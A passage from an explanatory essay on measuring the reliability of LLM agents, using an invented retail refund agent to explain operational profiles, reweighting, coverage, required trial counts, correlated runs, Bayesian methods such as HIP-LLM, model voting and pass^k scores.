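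The feature also has to be visible before anyone knows the right answer. Tunctürk and colleagues tested models that read a chemical's official safety page and list its hazard warnings, and they divided the chemicals into those with one warning and those with several. But the number of warnings is part of the answer so, as they acknowledge, nobody could sort a log of incoming requests that way without first doing the task. A real deployment would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule. Likewise, the retailer can't use "requests where the policy is confusing" as a kind unless it can recognise one on arrival. It could use "two or more items, at least one on sale" instead.

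If we used only two kinds of request, the 40% failure rate on gifts would be hidden in an average, but with 200, most kinds would get only one or two trials, too few to estimate their failure rates. It's reasonable to start with a division that experienced staff find natural, then split any kind in which some requests fail much more often than others.

A language model can do most of the sorting, but it will make mistakes. When researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had three models sort programmers' messages into 16 types, the three agreed on 76.1% of the labels. The retailer should check a few hundred labels by hand, particularly for the least common kinds of request. For example, if the model wrongly labels 1% of the clothes requests as gifts, the gift share rises from 2% to 2.7%.

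The retailer then estimates what share of requests each type makes up. Suppose it sorts 1,000 requests and finds 20 gift returns. The estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Each percentage point of traffic that moves from clothes to gifts adds 0.38 points to the failure rate, so if gifts make up 3.1% of requests, the agent fails 5.2% of the time and the retailer loses money.

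Tunctürk and colleagues also allow for how little an assessor knows before looking at the log. If a log of *M* requests contains *m* of some kind, they let the expected share lie anywhere in the range

*m* ÷ (*s* + *M*) to (*m* + *s*) ÷ (*s* + *M*)

where *s* is the weight given to prior ignorance, measured in requests. With *s* = 2, a kind that appears twice in 100 requests gets a range of 2.0% to 3.9%, and one that appears 20 times in 1,000 gets 2.0% to 2.2%. A kind that never appears in 100 requests still gets an upper value of 2.0%. This is sensible, because its absence from a short log doesn't prove that it never happens. The range doesn't include the luck of which requests ended up in the log, so the retailer has to allow for that separately.

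For a large log, the main uncertainty is whether next month will resemble last month. The retailer can write down several plausible mixes, such as October's and December's, and check the claim against each. Sometimes the mix matters less than other sources of uncertainty. In their chemical example, Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-warning chemicals vary from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%. For a system of three models that vote, the range of estimated failure rates widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty came from how little they knew about the models.

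The last step is to add rare kinds of request where a mistake would be serious. Suppose that 0.5% of customers ask for a refund to a card they have since closed, which is 50 requests a month. A random test of 200 requests will include none of these 37% of the time (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). If the agent sends all 50 payments to the old cards, those failures alone reach half of the 1% limit on serious failures, and the retailer might launch without having seen a single case. So the tester should include some on purpose. Musa makes a similar adjustment for critical operations, and Zhao suggests collecting extra examples of rare but consequential requests, as long as the analysis accounts for the extra sampling.

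### Drawing the tests and reweighting the results

The correction is simple when the tester knows each kind's share in use. The overall failure rate is

failure rate = sum over all kinds of (share in use × failure rate on that kind)

In the ordinary mix, the weighted average is 0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 40%, or 4.8%. The tester tried as many gift returns as clothes returns, but this doesn't affect the result because the shares in the formula come from the log, not the test.

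An equivalent method, called importance sampling, weights each trial by the share of that kind of request in real use, divided by its share in the tests. The tester deliberately tries the requests most likely to fail more often than they occur in real use, then counts each of them for less.

| Kind of request | Trials | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes that don't fit | 100 | 2 | 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8 | 5.6 |
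| Faulty or damaged items | 100 | 5 | 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Missing parcels | 100 | 20 | 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 0.32 | 6.4 |
| Gift returns | 100 | 40 | 0.02 ÷ 0.25 = 0.08 | 3.2 |
| All requests | 400 | 67 | | 19.2 |

*Illustrative results for the invented refund agent.*

The weighted total is 19.2 failures in 400 trials, which is 4.8% again. The same trials give the engineers 67 failures to study and the manager an estimate of the failure rate in use. With December's shares, the weights become 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted total becomes 37, and the estimate becomes 9.25%, which the retailer could have calculated in October without running another trial.

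This costs very little precision. The typical chance error in the estimate is about 1.12 percentage points with 100 trials of each kind and 1.07 with 400 requests at random. It's possible to do better than both. The most precise estimate comes from giving each kind a number of trials proportional to

share in use × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the failure rate on that kind. For this agent the rule gives 214 clothes requests, 95 faulty items, 70 missing parcels and 21 gifts, and the typical error falls to 0.92 points. The tester doesn't know the failure rates in advance, of course, but a rough guess from fault-finding tests is enough to choose a sensible split.

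Reweighting can go wrong. If only 10 of the 400 requests tested were for clothes and the agent failed one of them, that one failure would add 7 points to the estimate. A kind with no trials has no failure rate to put in the formula, so reweighting can't account for it. The most serious mistake is to choose the hardest requests within each kind. If the 100 clothes requests all came from customers who had lost the receipt, a weight based on the share of clothes returns wouldn't correct for that. The tester has to draw requests at random within each kind or split the kind further.

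Real logs also contain many near-copies. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built a test set from its language-model traffic, most of which came from templates with a few details filled in. Random sampling preserved the mix of requests but filled the test set with near-copies. Methods that selected for maximum variety distorted the mix because they counted near-copies of a template as different requests. A compromise method gave nearly as much variety while staying closer to the real mix.

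The retailer could have the same trouble if a partner website sends it 500 returns a month in a fixed format. It can treat these as a separate kind, test a few dozen, and still give them their full 5% weight. It shouldn't delete them as duplicates, because they are real transactions and the agent may handle them unusually well or badly.

A company that often retests its agent will want a smaller set of questions. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied this for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, using records of 574 earlier test runs. The most accurate method chose questions adaptively. With 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, its scores differed from those on the full set by about one percentage point on average. But She and Lin deployed fixed subsets with a set proportion of questions at each level of difficulty, because these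 were simpler to operate.

This is good evidence that a small test can replace a large one. But the small test reproduces the large test's score, including any error caused by the large test's mix of tasks. If the retailer's full suite has too few gift returns, a representative subset will too.

### Three questions about coverage

A vendor may say that its tests have "95% coverage". This could mean that they include 95% of the kinds of request, 95% of the possible combinations of conditions, or the kinds of request that make up 95% of the traffic. The same tests can do very well by one of these measures and badly by another.

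The easiest check is whether the test includes every kind of transaction in the table. The four-kind test does, so its coverage in this sense is 100%. It would still be 100% if 397 of the 400 trials were gift returns and the other three kinds had one trial each.

Combinations of conditions are harder to test, because an agent may handle two conditions separately and fail when they occur together. Suppose a refund request varies in four ways. The customer paid by card, gift voucher or instalments; the person asking is the buyer or a gift recipient; the item was full price or on sale; and the parcel arrived or went missing. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible requests. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations, usually of two or three conditions, that appear in at least one test. These conditions form 30 pairs, such as "gift recipient and missing parcel", and six tests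 are enough to include them all.

| Test | Payment | Person asking | Price | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card | Buyer | Full | Arrived |
| 2 | Card | Recipient | Sale | Missing |
| 3 | Voucher | Buyer | Sale | Missing |
| 4 | Voucher | Recipient | Full | Arrived |
| 5 | Instalments | Buyer | Full | Missing |
| 6 | Instalments | Recipient | Sale | Arrived |

*An illustrative set of tests that covers every pair of conditions.*

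This is an efficient way to look for faults that occur only when two conditions are combined. The same six tests include only 24 of the 44 possible combinations of three conditions, or 55%. One of the missing combinations is a buyer asking about a sale item that arrived, which is probably among the most common requests the retailer gets. An agent that always got this request wrong could pass all six tests. The retailer should also leave combinations that can't happen out of the count, because otherwise no set of tests could reach 100%.

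The retailer can't tell from six tests with one request each how often any of these requests arrives. As Zhao points out, covering a seemingly representative range of tasks doesn't by itself establish that the tests match actual use. In an acceptance test, the proportions of requests have to match actual use, or the tester has to correct them by reweighting. The proportions hardly matter when the aim is to find faults, and checking pairs or triples of conditions is a better way to find what the testers have left out.

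All three measures depend on a list of kinds, and the list may be incomplete. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised while breaking codes in the Second World War, gives a rough idea of how much is missing:

share of traffic of kinds not yet seen ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (requests in the log)

Suppose the retailer sorts 1,000 logged requests into fine-grained kinds, and 12 of those kinds appear only once. About 1.2% of future requests, or 120 a month, will then be of kinds not in the log. If the retailer removed one request from the log at random, the chance that no other request of its kind remained would be 12 in 1,000, because only 12 requests are alone in their kind. The next customer's request is in almost the same position as the removed one, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

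If the agent failed on all of this unseen traffic and on 4.8% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be 5.9%. This assumption is pessimistic, but it shows that a small share of unseen traffic can determine whether the retailer makes money.

The estimate depends on how finely the retailer divides requests into kinds, since a finer division produces more kinds that appear only once. It also assumes that future requests will come from the same source as those in the log, so it doesn't account for changes such as a new product line or a postal strike. It also doesn't show what the unseen requests will be.

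### How closely agent benchmarks resemble real work

Several 2026 studies compare the usual agent tests with the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest, covering 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. The researchers used a language model to match a large sample of the tasks to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

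Together the benchmarks had tasks in 56.5% of the categories in a classification by field of work and 85.4% in a classification by skill. Coverage was higher by skill because one task can involve several general skills, such as finding and analysing information, while belonging to a single occupation. A benchmark's size had little to do with its coverage. WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks covered 8.7% of the fields, while GDPval's 220 tasks covered 47.8%.

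The proportions were further off. Benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues count about 88% of management work as digital, but management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and made up 0.3%. They think this is because researchers favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade. A retailer faces the same temptation, since tests about shoes in the wrong size are easy to write, while tests about gift returns need a giver, a recipient and a decision about who gets the money.

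Employment is only a rough guide to what agents should be able to do, though, because a field can employ millions of people who would never hand their work to an agent. The study is good evidence against treating a benchmark average as a measure of competence at work in general, but a retailer has no reason to match its own tests to the American labour market.

A comparison with logged use gets closer to what the retailer needs. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) compared SWE-Bench Pro, the set of programming problems in which OpenAI's audit found so many faults, with 4,782 sessions in which programmers used a coding agent in JetBrains software. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks but made up only about 45% of messages in the real sessions. Programmers also asked the agent to explain code, answer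 general questions, draw up plans, review changes and run commands, and they switched between these within a session.

That 45% comes only from sessions with at least three messages, which were a third of the total. Half of all sessions had just one message, and Slinko and colleagues don't report how closely those resemble the benchmark. When they sorted three public collections of programmers' conversations the same way, each had a different mix from the others and from JetBrains' users. They conclude that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should name their intended users and measure what those users do.

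To make the benchmark more like real use, they also split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several messages, so that the agent learned the requirements gradually, and ran four models on both versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, but the success rate didn't change in any consistent direction. With three runs per condition and no significance tests, they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a test can differ greatly from real use without giving a very different success rate. The retailer can only find out whether this is true of its own test by comparing the two.

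### Missing, private and outdated logs

A company launching a new service has no log to sample. Musa suggests using figures from an earlier release, a similar product, or the business case, which usually has to include an estimate of how much customers will use each function. If none of these is available, he recommends an informed guess, and says a profile with errors is far better than none.

He is right when the failure rates are similar across kinds, since the mix then makes little difference. For the refund agent, a guess could be dangerous, because the overall failure rate would pass 5% if gift returns rose from 2% to just over 2.5% of traffic at the expense of clothes. Before relying on a guessed profile, the retailer should work out how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. Here an error of about half a percentage point would change it, so the guess can't support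 a launch. If the agent instead failed on 3% of every kind, a guess would be good enough, because the overall rate would be 3% whatever the mix.

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, compares the usual sources of test requests. Tasks written by experts can have the most precise requirements. Real requests have authentic content, but they cover only what is in the data source and survives filtering. A simulated environment lets the tester check what the agent did, but only within the limits of what its developers built. A retailer with no customers yet could ask experienced staff to write the requests, then replace them with real ones as those arrive.

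Privacy can also prevent a company from using logs it already holds. Refund requests contain names, addresses and sometimes an account of an illness or a divorce. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), mostly at IBM, note that recording the full content of live traffic generally requires users' explicit consent, so they ran agents on public benchmarks and recorded those sessions.

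The retailer can measure the share of each kind of request without keeping anyone's messages, by sorting requests as they arrive and storing only the counts. Slinko and colleagues similarly reported only anonymous totals. To make the tests, staff can rewrite real requests with invented names and details while keeping the features that make them hard. If some customers consent to the use of their messages, the retailer can use those and reweight them to match each kind's share of all requests. But customers who consent may write differently from those who don't, and reweighting by kind won't correct for that.

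Public recordings are a risky substitute for a company's own. Gretz and colleagues compared public recordings with sessions they had recorded themselves, and found that four large models processed only about 60% as much work on the researchers' sessions as on the public ones. They were measuring server capacity rather than answer quality, but a company that had relied on the public data would still have bought too few servers.

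Even a complete log can be a poor guide to the messages an agent will receive, because customers wrote to the retailer's staff and may write differently to an agent. If replies are instant, they may ask about small refunds they wouldn't have bothered with before, or send one short line and wait to see what happens. In the JetBrains sessions, the first message averaged about 31 words and later ones 16 to 19.

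A test with fixed messages can't measure how users respond to what the agent did. Slinko and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test, where they fixed all the messages in advance so that every model would face exactly the same conversation. Simulated customers can react, but then the result depends on how well they imitate real ones. Shadow mode can't measure customers' responses to the agent either, because they are reading replies from a member of staff.

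Customers may also change their requests to get past the agent. If it refuses most gift returns, some recipients will start to claim that they bought the item themselves. Their requests will then look like ordinary clothes returns, and the failure rate on clothes returns will rise. Reweighting the old trials can't correct for this because they no longer represent current clothes returns, so the retailer has to draw fresh requests and test again.

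If only the mix of requests has changed, the fix takes much less work. The retailer can sort the first few weeks of live requests into the same four kinds and recalculate the weights without running another trial. If gifts turn out to be 3% of traffic and clothes 69%, the estimated failure rate rises from 4.8% to 5.2%.

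## How many trials are needed and what they prove

Version 1.3 had no serious failures in 200 test requests, but the retailer still couldn't claim a serious failure rate below 1%. An agent with an unacceptable serious failure rate of exactly 1% would have about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of handling 200 requests without a serious failure.

If *p* is the true failure rate, the chance of *n* clean trials is

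(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, the retailer needs a test that an agent exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time. For a limit of 1%, the retailer needs 299 trials with no failures, because an agent at the limit has just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without failing and just over a 5% chance of getting through 298. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a good estimate of the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when the limit *p* is small.

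If the retailer allows one failure, an agent can pass with none or with exactly one, and its chance of passing becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The test then has to be longer to keep this below 5%.

| Limit on the failure rate | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 trials | 93 | 124 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

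*Trials needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit.*

The retailer can check both parts of its claim on the same 299 requests. The agent passes if it has no serious failures and at most eight failures of any kind. Because it must meet both conditions, an agent whose true failure rate exceeds either limit in the claim still has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

The 95% describes the test, and it doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose the retailer tries 1,000 agents, of which 20 never fail seriously and 980 do so in 1% of transactions. All 20 good agents pass, but so do about 49 of the others, so most of the agents that pass are bad. (These figures are illustrative, like the others for the retailer.)

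A short test can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails seriously in 0.5% of transactions is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a serious failure. With 1,049 trials and up to five serious failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to 57%, while an agent at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time. A retailer that can run only 299 trials should look for an agent whose failure rate is far below the limit.

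### When the table applies

According to Zhao, this calculation assumes that the trials are independent draws from the operational profile, the grader is accurate, and the configuration stays the same throughout.

The retailer needs more trials if its grader misses some serious failures. If the grader misses a share *m* of them, the chance that it finds none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*(1 − *m*))ⁿ. Missing 20% raises the requirement from 299 trials to 373. If the grader misses every failure of some type, such as payments to a customer with a similar name, no number of trials will reveal those failures.

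The margin of error for a reweighted result, such as one from a test with 100 requests of each kind, must be calculated separately. If the vendor changes the model after 150 clean trials, the retailer can't combine them with 150 clean trials of the new version. Each set supports only the claim that its version's error rate is below about 2%. If the model hadn't changed, the 300 trials together would have supported a claim that the rate is below 1%.

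Running more trials is often the easy part. At the $0.61 per run that Yao and colleagues paid, 2,995 runs would cost about $1,800. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Doubts about the test software and the grader then become more important than the number of trials.

### Stopping and repairing

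Before it sees any results, the retailer has to decide when the test will end. Suppose it plans 299 trials, gets one serious failure and decides to continue to 473, where the table allows one. An agent at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test. It also has a 15% chance of failing exactly once in 299 trials, and then a 17% chance of getting through another 174 without a failure. Extending the test therefore adds 2.6 percentage points to the agent's chance of passing, so the retailer would accept it 7.6% of the time while claiming that the risk was 5%.

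Checking more often makes the problem worse. If the retailer recalculated the bound after every trial and stopped as soon as the bound fell below 5%, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would pass within 208 trials about 13% of the time. Sequential statistical methods allow for repeated checks, but the retailer must choose one before the trials begin. The retailer can always stop early to reject an agent that has failed too often, since this gives a bad agent no extra chance to pass.

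Repairs cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent has 100 faults, each of which causes a serious failure in one request in 5,000, for a total rate of 2%. A test of 299 requests finds about six of these faults, and the vendor repairs them perfectly. If the retailer reruns the same 299 requests, the agent passes them all, and the table appears to show a rate below 1%. But 94 faults remain, and the true rate is 1.88%. The agent would have only a 0.3% chance of passing 299 new requests without a serious failure.

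Real repairs can also introduce new faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that a long run without failures afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. The retailer should rerun the old requests to see whether the repair worked, then restart the acceptance test with new requests.

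Software engineers have tried to avoid starting again by using reliability growth models, which predict the current failure rate from the times between earlier failures. These models can work well for modest targets, but each improvement takes longer than the last. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, getting from the 40th failure to the 130th took nearly 11 times as much testing time as reaching the 40th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of less than four.

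### Repeated runs are not new tasks

A vendor with 50 test requests could run each ten times and report 500 trials. But if the agent misreads the clause about sale items, it may fail all ten runs of a sale-item request for the same reason. The last nine runs then add very little information about other requests.

A standard formula estimates how many independent trials the runs are worth:

effective trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

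Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs are worth 500 ÷ 5.5, or about 91 independent trials. If the correlation were 1, they would be worth only 50. Repeating the same 50 tasks more often would add little, because with a correlation of 0.5 even a million runs would be worth fewer than 100 trials.

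If all 500 runs were clean and the retailer treated them as independent, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 0.6%. With 91 effective trials the bound is about 3.2%, and with 50 it is 5.8%. The retailer can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count the 50 tasks as the trials.

If the retailer can do 500 runs, it will usually learn most about the overall failure rate from 500 different requests. Repeating requests makes more sense when they take a lot of work to write. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, running each of the 50 tasks a second time raises the effective sample size from 50 to 67, and a third run raises it to 75, so each extra run adds less. Repeated runs also show how consistent the agent is.

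Different requests can be related too. Zhao points out that they may share a user, an incident, a stored copy of the documents or a route through the service. Suppose the retailer draws 100 of its test requests from a single afternoon when the courier's tracking system was down. The results may make the agent look better or worse than it is, depending on how well it handles the outage. The retailer should reset the conversation between trials, and record the customer, date and data source for each so that it can analyse related requests as a group.

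### How HIP-LLM combines the evidence

The binomial calculation uses only the number of trials and failures. HIP-LLM, a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, also uses results on related tasks and prior beliefs about the model.

For one kind of request, it starts with a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate seems before testing. You can think of it as a set of imaginary earlier trials, with *α* failures and *β* successes. After *f* failures in *n* real trials, the average estimate of the failure rate is

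(*α* + *f*) ÷ (*α* + *β* + *n*)

This is called a beta-binomial model because it combines the beta distribution with a count of successes and failures. The result depends on the starting belief, especially when there are few trials.

| Starting belief | After 4 failures in 200 | After no failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist: 1 failure in 100 imaginary trials | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Sceptic: 2 failures in 20 imaginary trials | 2.7% | 5.0% |

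*Illustrative estimates for the invented refund agent.*

After 20 trials without a failure, the sceptic's estimate is six times the optimist's, but after 200 trials the two nearly agree. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for a set of defensible starting beliefs and reports the range of results.

HIP-LLM also pools results across related kinds of task. It assumes that success rates for kinds in the same domain cluster around a shared average, and it estimates both the average and the spread from all their results. The estimate for a kind with few trials therefore draws on results from the others, while the estimate for a kind with many trials depends mostly on its own. HIP-LLM then weights each kind by its share of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat domains such as coding and law as unrelated, on the grounds that they need different skills.

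In the illustrative figures, the agent fails on 2% of clothes returns and 40% of gift returns. If the retailer tested 500 clothes returns and only five gift returns, pooling the results could make the agent look much better at gift returns than it is. Pooling is more reasonable for shoes and coats, because their returns probably require the same skills.

HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance that an agent will succeed at every task in a future series. That chance falls quickly as the series gets longer. An agent known to fail 2% of the time has only a 13% chance of handling its next 100 requests without a failure.

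The range of results from varying the starting beliefs doesn't account for a mistaken operational profile, which is the assumed mix of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deliberately used the wrong mix in a simulation where they knew the true reliability was 58.6%. HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, all too low. Three simpler methods had almost the same error.

HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts fresh and doesn't affect the next, so it excludes agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. The refund agent might qualify if every transaction starts a new conversation, but not if it remembers earlier customers or if one mistaken refund changes how it handles the next request.

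### Three models and nine chemicals

Tunctürk and colleagues studied models that read chemical safety pages and applied HIP-LLM to a system in which three models vote. Their results show how much the choice of what to count can matter.

They saved the European Chemicals Agency's pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and gave each page to each model ten times. An answer was correct only if it listed exactly the same hazard warnings as the agency. Three of the 270 calls were lost to server errors. No model failed on the two substances with a single warning, so the differences came from the seven with several warnings.

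| System | Failures on the seven harder substances | Failure rate, counting runs | Failure rate, counting substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05%–3.6% | 0.4%–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2%–12.6% | 11.9%–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9%–37.7% | 32.7%–56.4% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6%–6.2% | 4.8%–40.7% |

*Estimates by Tunctürk and colleagues, who assume that 20% of pages in use list a single warning.*

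Counting every run as a separate trial gave a range of 0.036–0.062 for the vote, as a proportion. Counting each substance once widened the range to 0.048–0.407, which overlapped heavily with the range for the best model. The results don't show whether voting was better or worse than using GPT-5-mini alone.

The wider range is more believable because all seven Gemini failures came from one substance and all 30 Qwen failures came from three. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective number of trials somewhere between 9 and 267. GPT-5-mini's perfect score calls for similar caution. Under the binomial formula, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 4.2% for 70 independent trials, but it is 35% for seven. Even the 35% bound applies only to a random sample, and the researchers had picked the substances ad hoc.

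The ranges in the table show how the average estimate changes with the starting belief. They aren't confidence intervals, because they don't account for chance variation in the test results.

Voting can do worse than the best model because two weak models can outvote a strong one. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently at the rates in the test, they would both fail on about 4.3% of the harder pages, while GPT-5-mini didn't fail on any. Counting every such case as a failed vote may overstate the failures, because two models can make different mistakes and leave the majority correct on each warning.

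In the actual votes, the system failed once in 70 attempts on the harder pages, when a server error had removed Gemini's answer and one of the remaining models missed a warning. An estimate based on these votes gives 1.2% to 5.0%, which is better than the calculated range but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same page, although about three shared failures would be expected if their failures were independent. But Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap by luck alone.

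It is generally risky to assume that separate systems will fail independently. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, one program's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Models may also share training data, instructions and source documents. If the retailer gives three models the same out-of-date returns policy, all three may vote for the same wrong refund.

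The software that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a vote counter that failed on 5% of pages would raise the system's failure rate to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini's alone. A vendor that offers the retailer three agents should therefore test them together with the voting software, and compare their joint decisions with those of the best single agent.

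### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so serious that a limit of 1%, or even 0.1%, would be far too high. Suppose the refund agent could send the retailer's entire customer list to a stranger, and the retailer would tolerate this in at most one request in a million. To show that the agent meets this limit, the retailer would need about three million trials without a leak, which is 25 years of requests at 10,000 a month.

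The usual target for civil airliners is even stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that when software has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other knowledge should give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require first observing a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, 2,995 refund trials without a failure give only even odds that the next nine days of requests will be free of failures.

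Butler and Finelli (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, they calculate that a single failure would take over a million years of testing to appear, on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

However, they acknowledge that a system can be tested in much less time if it handles few inputs and each is quick to test. A refund agent is closer to this case than an aircraft is. It receives a request every four or five minutes, and many copies can run in parallel. Three million simulated refunds might cost about $1.8 million, so time and money don't make the test impossible. But the retailer would also have to know that its test shop and grader were accurate to about one case in a million, which is much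 harder to show.

The obvious reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. The vendor may have built similar agents before, and engineers may have inspected the code. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but doubt that it can help enough. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at

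(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After ten successes, the probability that the next product will meet its target is 11/12, or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that it will miss, even if all ten earlier products really met their targets and the new one is similar to them. The authors say no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses earlier evidence without asking the assessor to describe every belief in detail. Suppose an assessor can justify a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some low value *ε*, but can't say anything more. The cautious approach is to choose the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with this. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than a limit *L* is then at least

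*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

Suppose the assessor is initially 50% confident that the agent fails seriously in no more than 0.05% of transactions. After 299 trials with no serious failures, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the agent meets the retailer's 1% limit. Confidence that it meets a 0.1% limit rises only to 54%, because an agent that failed slightly more often than that would also have a good chance of passing all 299 trials.

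This simple version still assumes independent trials. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) develop conservative bounds for assessors whose tests may be correlated and who can justify only limited prior knowledge. They intend the method for tests that use randomly generated inputs and follow good statistical practice, so it can't correct for a badly chosen set of requests.

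Engineers disagree about what to do when a required failure probability can't be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners think demanding failure probabilities for design faults wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Others have defended certifying systems without a failure probability, on the grounds that a one-in-a-billion rate is impossible to prove. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions because the uncertainty remains even if nobody quantifies it. They think the assessment should show openly when the evidence gives only limited confidence.

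They also reject the idea that testing has one fixed limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. The retailer can easily gather enough evidence for a 5% limit and, with more work, for a 1% limit. Those tests are worth running even though they can't rule out a one-in-a-million event.

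For the rarest failures, it is often easier to make the damage impossible than to prove that the agent will never attempt it. If the agent's account can read only the current customer's order, the agent can't send out the whole customer list through that account. The retailer still has to test the access rule, but this is usually much simpler than testing a language model on three million requests. Spending limits can also reduce the cost of other failures.

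Zhao allows containment and monitoring to support a reliability claim if the assessor states what each contributes and where it stops working. For example, a limit on each payment does not prevent thousands of small wrong payments. Littlewood and Strigini mention another option, accepting a less stringent requirement at the start of a system's working life. People then decide openly how much risk to accept while experience accumulates.

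## Testing consistency, changed conditions and self-assessment

Two refund agents can have the same failure rate and still suit different jobs. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every test request, while agent B always succeeds on the same 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%. If the retailer runs each request once, both agents score about 90%, so it can distinguish them only by running the requests repeatedly. (These figures, like the others for the retailer, are illustrative.)

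Two scores summarise repeated runs. As before, pass@k requires at least one success in *k* attempts at a task. The stricter score, **pass^k**, requires all *k* to succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, its chances on that task are

at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

all successes = *p*ᵏ

and the two scores are the averages of these over all tasks.

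| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Most customers make a request once, so with 10,000 requests a month both agents produce about 1,000 failures. Neither pass@k nor pass^k measures this failure rate. pass@k is useful when somebody can keep the best of several attempts, such as a programmer who tests eight versions of a fix. The retailer can't issue a refund eight times and keep the best attempt. It cares more about pass^k, which indicates whether eight customers with the same request would all get the right answer.

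If a task has *s* successes in *n* runs, the usual estimate of its pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the runs. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but that method gives slightly too high an estimate on average. The usual estimate needs at least *k* runs, so five runs are too few for pass^8.

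An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would succeed on all of eight attempts for about 1.7% of tasks. An agent that always passed the same 60% of tasks and always failed the rest would do so for 60%. Real agents usually fall between the two. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites a τ-bench result in which agents that succeed on 60% of single attempts may succeed on every repeat for only 25% of tasks.

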